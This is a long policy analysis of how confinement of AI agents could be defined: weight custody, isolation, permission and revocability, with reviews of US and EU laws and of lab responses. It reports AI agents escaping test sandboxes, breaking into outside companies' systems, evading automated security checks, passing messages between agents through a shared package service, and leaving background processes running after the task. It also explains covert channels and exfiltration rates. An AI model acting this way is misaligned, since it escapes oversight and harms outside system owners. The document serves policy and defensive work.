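# Defining confinement for AI agents that act on the open internet

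## Where an AI agent runs and where it acts

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out what the model writes, so its output can run programs, edit files, buy services or send messages. Confinement means limits on where an agent may run and what it may affect. A company can set these limits for its own agents as it sees fit, but two companies or two states that want to hold each other to the same limit must first agree on what confinement means.

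An AI agent can open accounts, start programs and change other people's computers while the file that makes up its model stays on the developer's infrastructure. Confinement could be defined as a rule that every AI system must stay on that infrastructure, but in practice such a rule usually protects only the file. How an agent can act elsewhere while the file stays in place depends on what the agent consists of and who owns each part.

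### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, which is stored as a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. The weights do nothing until a server loads them, takes in text and computes a continuation. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a bare language model as a function from a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) to a probability for each possible next token. Such a model has no side effects and keeps nothing from one call to the next.

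The harness, which is ordinary software, carries out the agent's actions. It sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are operations the harness can perform on request, such as running a command or fetching a web page. The model responds with the name of a tool and the inputs for it. The harness then performs the operation and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to produce its next output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this cycle of planning, acting and observing the agentic loop, and does not count a system without one as an agent.

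Most agents also have a sandbox, a restricted computing environment where the harness runs the code the model writes, so that errors stay inside. They also have credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to an outside service that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. What an agent can do on the internet depends largely on its credentials and on egress, the traffic that leaves its network.

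Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that put the harness, the sandbox and the session log in a single container, a sealed-off software environment on a server. When the container failed, the session was lost. Code written by the model ran in the same container as the credentials. Customers who wanted the agent to work inside their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves. Anthropic therefore separated these parts. The harness now calls the sandbox from outside, like any other tool, and the credentials are kept in a vault that code in the sandbox cannot reach. Anthropic's engineers call the model and harness the "brain" and the sandboxes and tools the "hands", and they write that they "make no assumptions about the number or location of brains or hands".

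When an agent's parts run on separate machines, those machines can have different owners. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option for customers in which the agentic loop stays on Anthropic's servers while the tools run on the customer's machines, or on those of a third company such as Cloudflare or Vercel. Coding agents are often split at a different point. When Li and colleagues tested three of them (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), the harness ran on the researchers' own machines and called a commercial model over a network. One could reasonably say that either kind of agent is in the developer's data centre, in the customer's office or on a rented machine that belongs to neither.

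### The hosting example

An agent's parts can be spread widely even during an ordinary job, as in this invented case, the hosting example. A developer in one country runs a model on its own servers. A customer in a second country runs the harness and a sandbox on machines it rents from a cloud provider, and pays the developer for each request to the model. The customer is the agent's principal, the person or body on whose behalf it acts. One of the customer's employees asks the agent to publish a website for the company's catalogue and gives it a small budget.

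The agent opens an account with a hosting company in a third country and receives a token that lets it issue commands on that account. It rents a server there and puts the site on it. The catalogue changes daily, so the agent also schedules a job on the rented server. Each night the job sends the latest stock list to the model on the developer's servers, gets back a revised page and publishes it. The job needs a key to call the model, so the agent leaves a copy of the customer's key on the rented server. The harness then reports that the task is complete, and the customer shuts down the harness and the sandbox.

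With each step more things exist, in more places, and different people can end them:

| Step | What exists | Where | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Weights and the servers that run them | Developer's data centre | Developer |
| | Harness, sandbox, key to the model | Customer's cloud | Customer; cloud provider; the developer can cancel the key |
| The agent opens an account | Account | Hosting company's records | Hosting company; customer, if someone there knows of it |
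| | Token for the account | Customer's cloud | Hosting company; customer |
| The agent rents a server and publishes the site | Server, website, monthly bill | Hosting company's data centre | Hosting company; anyone who holds the token |
| The agent schedules the nightly job | Job and a second copy of the key | Rented server | Hosting company; anyone who holds the token; the developer can cancel the key but cannot delete the job |
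| The customer shuts down the harness and sandbox | Account, server, site, bill, job, copied key | Hosting company | Hosting company; customer, if it kept the token or can prove that the account is its own |

The weights never move, but by the end the rented server acts as a harness, since it calls the model and carries out the reply. In effect, a second, very simple agent is running on a machine whose owner has no contract with the developer. The developer sees only requests that carry a customer's valid key. If the developer cancels the key, the job fails every night from then on, but the server, the site and the bill remain. The hosting company can delete everything on its machines but has no particular reason to delete a paying customer's property. The customer has the most reason to remove the server and the site but may not know they exist.

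Records help only in part. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which an engineer can reconstruct a whole run. Such a log in the customer's cloud would record that the agent had scheduled the job, but not what the job did on the rented server in the following months. The copied key is another worry. In explaining why they built the vault, Anthropic's engineers point out that an attacker who obtains such credentials can start new sessions without restrictions. Reid and colleagues argue more generally that as agents move from systems that one organisation governs into open environments, the available controls move out of the deploying organisation's reach and come to depend on shared rules and public infrastructure.

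Companies already sell most of what the example requires. Cloudflare (2026), which hosts websites, announced in April that an agent could open an account with it, start a paid subscription, buy a domain name and receive a token for publishing code. The payments company Stripe vouches for the user's identity. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms of service, and Stripe by default caps what the agent can spend with any one provider at $100 a month. These checks limit who can start such a project and what it costs, but they don't set a date for it to end.

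*Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, describes a later product that gives agents accounts without sign-up. Cloudflare deletes these accounts after 60 minutes unless a person claims them, so the nightly job would probably have been deleted before it first ran. On an ordinary account, the job would keep running until somebody stopped it. This difference does not depend on the model or where its weights are.

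### Four events called escape

In news coverage, "escape" can refer to at least four different things that can go wrong in such a setting. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* uses the word for agents that leave a test environment, referring to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. An opinion column, The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, mentions escape from test environments and unauthorised access to other firms' systems in a single sentence. Another column, The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), treats both that break-in and a loophole in a test sandbox as cases of "escaping containment".

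Someone, or the agent itself, may copy the weights to a machine outside the developer's control. The holder of the copy can then run the model without the developer's servers, monitoring or consent, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A rule about the developer's infrastructure most plainly forbids this kind of copying, but it is not the escape that the three articles describe.

An agent leaves its sandbox when it reaches a file, machine or network that the sandbox was meant to block. Whether an act counts depends on the sandbox's rules, so fetching a public web page is a breach only where the rules forbid it. No outsider is harmed if everything the agent reaches belongs to the company testing it. The Korea Times gives the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the American firm Frontier Security, the model exploited a loophole in its sandbox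 during a cybersecurity test.

Entering an outside system without permission differs from escaping a sandbox because the system has an owner who did not agree to the test. It also need not involve a sandbox, since an agent with open web access can break into someone's computer through a connection its operators deliberately gave it. In the July incident, the agents left their test environment and then entered Hugging Face's systems, which may be one reason the press has conflated the two.

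The remaining event is a process that keeps running after the task is over, which can happen without any break-in. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes a case in which an agent with a monitoring task started two background programs, neither with a condition for stopping, and announced that the setup was complete. When the user asked what ten such requests would lead to, the agent correctly answered that the programs would waste resources and be hard to kill later, but it left the existing ones running. A request to relay messages led to a scheduled job with no end date. The researchers were testing whether they could induce endless loops, so these cases are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, though the paper describes the requests as routine.

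An operator who notices such a process may still fail to end it. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the stop command in Claude Code reported success and removed the task from its list while the underlying process kept running. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool for stopping them. Codex CLI stopped its task properly. Each result held in all five runs, though the researchers calculate that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. These processes ran on the same machine as the harness, where stopping them should be easier than stopping the nightly job in the hosting example, which runs on another company's server in another country.

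Only this last event occurs in that example. The weights do not move, the customer deliberately gave the agent access to the web, and the hosting company willingly sold it an account and a server. Two states could therefore sign a ban on "escape" and disagree in good faith about whether the customer's agent had broken it.

### What a shared definition could forbid

Older usage does not settle which of these events a shared definition of confinement should forbid, because Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) concerned a program that might leak its user's data. Limits on agents also need not be limits on place. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that, wherever the model runs, carry out their principals' instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. The treaty would still have to state what the agents may not do.

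There are four competing definitions of confinement. Under the custody definition, a system is confined if its weights stay in approved places, so the hosting example passes. Under the isolation definition, it is confined if it has no path to the open internet, so the example fails from the start. Under the permission definition, it is confined if a grant covers every action it takes or causes. A grant is permission from someone entitled to give it for a stated operation on a stated resource, so the result depends largely on whether "publish a website" includes a nightly job. Under the revocability definition, a system is confined if people can trace everything it starts back to the system and shut all of it down. This applies above all to its persistent resources, which are the accounts, credentials, servers and scheduled jobs that outlast the task. Another view is that states should define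 no boundary and should instead prohibit harmful results or restrict dangerous capabilities, wherever a system runs and whatever it touches.

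## Confinement as custody of the model's weights

To apply the custody definition, an inspector has to establish only which copies of the weights exist and whether each is in an approved place, such as a data centre that the developer has declared. The inspector does not have to determine what the agent was trying to do, what its instructions allowed or whether anyone was harmed. This is an advantage because two hostile states could argue about any of those questions for years.

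Weights suit such a rule because a developer can list every copy, record which machine stores it and restrict who can open it. The developer can also show that two copies are identical by comparing their fingerprints, short numbers computed from each file's contents. States have often begun arms-control agreements with lists of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties provided inventories of their capital ships, and the START I treaty of 1991, whose parties declared the locations of their strategic arms.

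The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy, and whoever holds it can retrain the model to drop its refusals and copy it again. In the hosting example, the developer could make the nightly job fail by cancelling a key only because the job had to call weights on the developer's servers. If the job had called a stolen copy, the developer could not have stopped it. Monitoring, refusals and shutdown also depend on who has the weights. This is probably the best argument for custody, though it makes custody more a precondition for the other definitions than an alternative to them.

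Unlike a warship, a model's weights can be copied while the original stays in place, so an inspector who finds every listed copy where it should be cannot tell whether unlisted ones exist. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), proposals for international agreements instead "largely rely on controlling the hardware needed to build frontier AI systems". Since a thief needs chips to run a stolen model, a register of chips might in principle supplement a register of weights.

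In practice the backup looks weak. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted allows sets of chips to stay outside declared facilities if their capacity is no greater than that of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them hold 1.28 terabytes, enough for a model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers) at one byte each. A thief could therefore run a very large stolen model on chips that cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that no party would have to declare. *How to Catch a GPU* also questions whether methods that can find a large data centre would find a facility the size of a single rack. Custody therefore has to depend mainly on guarding the file.

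### What official texts protect

The strictest proposed treaty would do little to confine the weights of existing models. Scher and colleagues drafted it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants states to halt progress towards superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, place runs above 10^22 under supervision, move larger sets of chips into declared facilities and restrict research on better algorithms. These provisions are meant to stop anyone from creating a more capable model. Scher and colleagues expect monitored chips to go on running existing services such as ChatGPT.

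The draft's definition of AI includes systems "taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains", but its articles on training, chips and research set no limits on those actions. The rule closest to custody is that inspectors "may not remove electronic storage devices or data from the training facility". But on request, a state must give the agreement's technical body checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, including the final trained version. A custody clause added to this draft would therefore have to list that body as an approved holder of weights.

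Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for concentrating on training. They argue that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. They judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through their own work. But they concede that once someone has trained a model that could cause catastrophe merely by running, governments must control use as well as training.

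California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of frontier models to publish how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York defines frontier models as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* quotes the duty from the Californian law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording. The duty concerns custody of the weights, but developers choose the standard of security.

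The rules on reporting incidents are narrower than the duty to describe security. As amended, New York's law requires a report in four situations:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
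- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under this wording, a foreign intelligence service could steal all the weights of a developer's best model, and the developer would not have to report it to New York if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived the company. The law's reporting rule is weaker in this respect than the custody definition. California's law also requires reports of incidents involving weights or loss of control only when they cause death or injury, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The main difference between the states is the reporting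 deadline. New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's earlier version of the law, which the governor signed in December 2025, was broader. It covered incidents that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm followed. The National Law Review lists among the law's examples the "escape of model weights" and a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at user request". The second phrase describes an agent that acts outside while its weights stay inside, and the amended text has no equivalent. However, lawyers could dispute, for instance, whether the nightly job in the hosting example was "at user request".

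A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes further than either state. Representative Obernolte put it forward in July. It copies New York's list but drops the condition of death or injury from the entries on weights and loss of control, so the entry on loss of control reads only "Loss of control of such model". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary by a self-described non-lawyer, takes this to mean that any breakout from a test sandbox must be reported to the federal government within 72 hours. That reading is plausible, but the bill's definitions do not include loss of control.

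Whether a company has lost control of a model could depend on the definition of "model". New York's law defines an AI model as a "system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and a company can lose control of such a system while still possessing the weights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, instead defines a model as "the set of parameter values or weights" that make up a mathematical function. A company whose weights are still secure could argue that it has not lost control of a model in that sense, whatever its agents have done. If a treaty adopted this definition, "control of the model" would mean only custody of the weights, even if no one had intended that.

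The European Union's AI Act imposes more general duties. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, and to secure both the model and its infrastructure. As described there, neither duty depends on whether the weights have moved.

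| Text | Would it cover an agent that acts outside while its weights stay inside? |
|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Not under the articles on training, chips and research |
| New York, as first signed | Yes, if the agent went beyond the user's request and showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| New York, as amended | Only with death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk |
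| California's SB 53 | Loss of control counts only with death or injury, as in New York |
| FRONTIER bill | Probably, depending on what "loss of control" means |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Possibly, if the incident is serious and the model is on the market |

### Whether the July incident was reportable

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien conclude that the break-in "likely falls below" the reporting thresholds of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. They warn that incidents of this severity can go entirely unreported under all three laws. Even when an incident crosses a threshold, the developer has to send little more than a summary.

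Most of New York's list supports their view. The Next Web reports that the agents obtained credentials and downloaded private code, and mentions neither stolen weights nor injuries. OpenAI lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense, but the law also requires death or injury. An unsupervised cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but the damage would have to exceed $1 billion, not including any fall in the value of a company's shares.

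The entry on deception is harder to dismiss. It requires no injury, and according to The Next Web, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems, and arguably did not design the test to make them deceive OpenAI. A regulator could reasonably say that evading an automated check is a deceptive technique against the developer, and that a successful attack on another company shows increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reply that evading software deceives nobody. Covino and colleagues' conclusion is therefore sound for three of New York's four entries but open to dispute for deception.

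New York could not have demanded a report in any case. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, more than five months after the break-in.

The doubt about Europe comes instead from The Next Web's reading of Article 55, under which the duties begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to an internal research model that it never released. No court or regulator has confirmed this journalist's interpretation. It may also be incomplete, because Covino and colleagues name a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, among those involved. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market in July, OpenAI might have owed the AI Office a report on that model's part in the attack, though not on the unreleased model's larger part.

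A legislature can avoid this gap. New York's reporting rule has no exemption for unreleased models, and a report must state whether the incident arose from internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The analysis of the July incident does not depend on where OpenAI's weights were. Covino and colleagues seem to have drawn the same lesson. They want Congress to ask AI companies how often an internal model has acted outside its authorised boundary. Their examples are escaping a sandbox, entering a system without being granted access, obtaining credentials that nobody issued to it and disabling monitoring, all of which an agent can do without moving its weights.

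### A limit on outgoing traffic

A developer can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that store them. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At a limit of one megabit (a million bits) per second, copying out the weights would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The delay gives the developer time to notice the theft. According to Covino and colleagues, OpenAI found evidence of the July escape nine or ten days after it began. With a limit of one megabit per second, about a tenth of the file could leave in that time, which would be of little use to a thief.

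If the developer applies the limit to each connection separately, ten connections at one megabit per second each can carry the file out in about nine days. Compressing the model to half a byte per parameter halves the time. A larger difficulty is that customers have to receive their answers. If a million people use the service at once and each receives 50 bytes of text per second, roughly eight words, the service sends out 400 megabits per second. A thief who could use that capacity could remove the whole file in under six hours. The developer therefore has to apply the strict limit to the machines that store the weights and send answers through a separate, closely checked route.

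For an agent's actions the figures look quite different. A command to rent a server or delete a database may take up 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, and at one megabit per second it leaves in 4 milliseconds. Tightening the limit hardly helps:

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time for one terabyte of weights | Time for a 500-byte command | Commands possible per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4 microseconds | 21.6 billion |
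| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 4 milliseconds | 21.6 million |
| 1 kilobit per second | 254 years | 4 seconds | 21,600 |

At a limit of one kilobit per second, copying out the model's weights would take about 250 years, but the agent could still issue a command every four seconds, because the weights file is two billion times as large as a command. A limit on volume can therefore protect the weights, but any limit that allows useful work will also let harmful commands through. An instruction to publish a catalogue can be exactly as long as an instruction to erase a stranger's files. To stop harmful actions by restricting traffic, a developer would have to inspect what each message does or cut the connection altogether.

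### Where the developer's infrastructure ends

Even for the weights alone, "the developer's infrastructure" describes a place poorly. Many companies run models in rented clouds, where another firm owns the building and maintains the machines while the developer controls the software. The phrase could mean property the developer owns, machines it rents, or any machine it has the passwords to, and these can be in different countries. Scher and colleagues deal with a similar problem for chips by ignoring ownership. Under their draft, each state is responsible for the chips in its jurisdiction, larger sets must be kept in declared facilities, and the owners can keep using them remotely. A custody clause could take the same approach, but it would then protect declared facilities regardless of who owned them.

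A list of approved places also doesn't restrict what happens inside them. The Next Web reports that in July the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. An agent with such access might copy the weights from one approved machine to another, or start copies of the model that nobody had asked for. Every copy would still be in an approved place. A clause forbidding this would have to cover who may copy or run the weights as well as where they may be.

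The phrase is even harder to apply when the weights are on customers' servers. New York's law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", so a lawful deployment can put a copy of the weights on a customer's machines. The developer may then have a contract with the customer but no practical way to check what happens to the file. States could add customers' premises to the list of approved places, but if the list grew from five easily inspected data centres to several thousand server rooms, it might be nearly useless.

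Custody cannot be enforced once weights are openly published, because anyone can download them. The duties in California and New York to describe security cover only "unreleased" weights, and the FRONTIER bill uses the word "nonpublic". Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above their proposed limit by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, and they accept that states cannot feasibly prevent people from using them. Their draft agreement would only cap further training of such models, at 10^23 operations. Companies in China and the United States, the two states that matter most to an agreement, publish weights. The large models that Scher and colleagues cite include DeepSeek-R1, from China, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

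A custody treaty could exempt published weights, but an agent built on them would then count as confined wherever it ran, even on a computer it had broken into. Without an exemption, both China and the United States would be in breach as soon as the treaty took effect. The drafters could instead regulate the act of publication, because a custody rule can't control weights after they are published. The FRONTIER bill takes a step toward such a rule by listing the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that may require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

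## Confinement as isolation from the open internet

The isolation definition allows a system no path to the open internet. Of the four definitions, it is the closest to what computer scientists first meant by confinement. In a 1973 note, Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data, perhaps to calculate a tax bill. The program returns a result, but it might also pass the data to the program's author. Lampson wanted rules that would let the customer use such a program without trusting it.

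### Lampson's rules

The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson accepted that this would work but thought it impractical, since almost any useful program has to call the operating system. His next rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs, but any that the customer does not trust must also be confined, as must any untrusted programs those call.

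Lampson also sorted the ways information can leave a program into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places, such as files, where a program can write something for another program to read later. Legitimate channels carry output that the program is supposed to produce. His example was the bill for the service, since the program's author could receive the bill and learn something from the amount. Covert channels are features of the machine that nobody designed to carry information. For example, a program can make a shared computer busier or less busy, and anyone who measures the computer's speed can read the signal. For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed that the customer should decide in advance what goes into them, so that a bill always set at $10, for example, would reveal nothing.

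The hosting example has all three kinds of channel. The rented server stores whatever the agent puts there, the hosting company sends a monthly bill, and anyone who watches the traffic can see the timing of the nightly requests.

Transitivity makes the job in that example impossible. The agent's first outside call goes to the hosting company, which the customer cannot trust in Lampson's sense because it would serve the agent like any other paying client. The customer would therefore have to confine the hosting company and the server it rents out, but a server that isn't allowed to send data to strangers cannot host a website.

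The nightly job also exposes a gap in the transitivity rule, which restricts the calls a confined program makes. Here, the rented server calls the model, and the model only answers. Lampson let a program return its results to its caller because he assumed the caller was the customer with the private data. In the hosting example, the caller is a machine on the open internet that holds a copied key. An isolation rule for agents would have to limit who may call the model as well as what the agent may reach.

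OpenAI's test environment in July broke the transitivity rule. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes without internet access in which agents could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. The service had its own internet connection for downloading packages. The cryptographer Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, calls it the agents' "only permitted network egress". Each sandbox was therefore indirectly connected to the internet, and the agents found ways to reach the internet through the service. They also left one another messages on it, which made it a storage channel between agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart.

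Applying transitivity strictly means having to trust many components. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists components whose failure would undermine the whole system. They include the model's weights and standing instructions, the sandboxes, the brokers that pass on tool calls, the store of credentials and the index of a company's private documents. To confirm that an agent had no path to the internet, an inspector would have to examine most of these, not just the cable at the edge of the building.

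### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a stricter and more general test in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). They called it noninterference. In slightly simplified notation, a party A does not interfere with outsiders O if

see(O, w) = see(O, purge(A, w)) for every w

where:

- A is the confined party, here the agent;
- O is everyone outside;
- w is any sequence of actions, by A or by anyone else, in the order in which they happen;
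- purge(A, w) is the same sequence with all of A's actions deleted;
- see(O, w) is everything the outsiders can observe once the sequence w has run.

Isolation requires that outsiders observe exactly what they would have observed if the agent had done nothing. Lampson worried about leaks of data, but this condition also covers damage, because a person whose files an agent has deleted can see that they are gone.

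Suppose that w consists of three actions in the hosting example: a visitor tries to open the catalogue, the agent publishes it, and the visitor tries again. The visitor sees an error and then the catalogue. If we delete the agent's action, the visitor sees two errors, so the two sides of the equation differ. The equation must hold for every w, so this one sequence is enough for the agent to fail. Any agent that books, buys, sends or publishes something fails in the same way, whether the action is harmless or harmful, and the failure comes from doing what its principal wanted.

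An agent that only reads web pages is not isolated, because it must send a request to read each page. The site's owner can see when the request arrived, where it came from and which page it was for. If a site has 1,024 pages, the choice of one page carries 10 bits of information, so an agent can transmit 1,000 bits by requesting 100 pages. That is 125 bytes, enough for a password or a short message. Requests also use server capacity, and enough of them can stop the server working. OpenAI's package service failed on 4 July under sustained traffic from agents.

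An offline copy of the same pages does pass if someone made it before the agent started and the agent cannot influence its contents. The equation limits only what flows outward, so an agent could read a saved copy of much of the web and remain perfectly isolated.

The formula is more lenient where people act on an agent's output. If an employee reads the agent's draft and types it into a website, the typing is the employee's action, so it stays in the sequence when we delete the agent's actions. Outsiders see the same text either way, and the agent passes. If the employee instead presses a button that publishes whatever file the agent has written, deleting the agent's actions changes what outsiders see, so the agent fails, even though the public reads the same words as if the employee had retyped them. A treaty that relied on noninterference would have to define what counts as the agent's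 own act when a person stands between the agent and the network.

### The case for isolation in training and testing

These difficulties matter much less in training and testing, where outsiders are not supposed to notice anything. Developers also know least about a model at that stage, and they often run it with fewer safeguards to measure what it can do.

Isolation suits this stage because nobody has to judge what the agent intended. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet in or through an outside company's test environment and entered the systems of three organisations. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic still could not say how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.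 Its investigators were rerunning the models in altered environments and examining their internal states to find out. The isolation definition does not need those answers to establish a breach, because the models were not confined if their environment had a path to the internet, and it did.

A developer can also write the rule down before a test begins. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models in a sandbox whose only external connection is to the model's own API, the interface through which software calls the model. The API keys stay outside the sandbox. An engineer can check this configuration without knowing the task, and the same description works for thousands of tests, whereas a list of permitted actions would have to change with each task.

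Violations are also easy to recognise, since any other outbound connection is one, but somebody still has to act on them. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents with disallowed internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance of what the agents were doing.

A written rule is also worth little if nobody tests the environment. In Anthropic's incidents, the prompt said that the model had no internet access when it did. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now wants evaluators to verify the configuration before each evaluation. It also wants them to have the model look for weaknesses, first by studying the configuration and then by trying to get out. These attempts should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection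 and ideally inside a second sandbox, and the model should have instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Prompts should also say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the configuration is wrong, whereas a false statement may lead the model to doubt that the systems it finds are real.

### What the laboratories have changed since July

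OpenAI announced in August that it was moving model-written code into more isolated sandboxes. It had also built network controls meant to prevent any single failure of a workload or supporting service from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks. This amounts to a practical version of transitivity. OpenAI still lets some services connect to both sides but tries to put a second barrier behind each one.

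A second barrier helps a great deal if the two fail independently. If each fails in one run out of 100, both fail together in one run out of 10,000. But Anthropic notes that evaluators run cybersecurity tests many thousands of times. Over 10,000 runs, the chance of at least one escape would be 63%. The real figure could be higher, because agents that share discoveries, as OpenAI's did, are not making independent attempts.

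Both companies have therefore added monitoring. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or in evaluation. It expects staff who receive the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is encouraging but probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring.

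Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, briefly for those it ran itself and longer for those run by outsiders. It also paused riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests into stronger sandboxes and built an automated classifier that looks for attempts to escape or for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach something outside. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems.

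Anthropic decided to block all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default as part of a company-wide security effort, not in response to the events of July. The effort began in early April, when Anthropic judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

The widest restriction followed on 9 October. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic cut off all its internal evaluations from the live internet after finding further cases in which Claude had acted improperly on real websites. Previously, only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations had been cut off. The wider restriction will last until Anthropic confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour, which suggests that the company regards full isolation as temporary. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access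 in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes the same decision as an expansion of restrictions, so it is not quite clear whether any exceptions remain. When Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the reported cases, the tools stopped all of them. This was a fairly easy test, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

Isolation can still fail after such work. Green writes that in late September OpenAI paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model because an agent had reached a chatbot outside the company. About two months after the July break-in, OpenAI had still not achieved isolation where it wanted it. The new barriers were not necessarily weak, since some of OpenAI's workloads had still been waiting for upgrades in August.

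### Differences between sandboxes

If two states agreed that agents under test must stay in a sandbox, one might supply a machine with no network connection and the other a program that relies on the agent's code to avoid the network voluntarily. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a proposed standard published in March 2026 and still under review, offers a way to tell them apart. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes its scale, which rates the strength of each of a sandbox's seven layers from 0 to 4. The article's author runs Coder, which sells environments for running AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in the view that better sandboxes would have prevented the July incident.

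| Strength | What enforces the limit | Illustration for network access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The agent's code can connect to anything |
| 1 | The cooperation of the code inside | A setting asks programs to use an approved route, and a program can ignore it |
| 2 | Software that the code inside cannot bypass but an operator can reconfigure | All traffic has to pass through a filtering service |
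| 3 | The kernel, the core of the operating system, with no way to undo the limit once it applies | The kernel refuses connections for as long as the program runs |
| 4 | The absence of the thing itself | The sandbox has no network device |

The layers besides the network are the separation of the agent's code from the host machine, limits on computing resources, access to files, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and records of what it did. The taxonomy also has rules that link scores to threats. For example, data theft counts as addressed if the file, network and credential layers all score at least 2.

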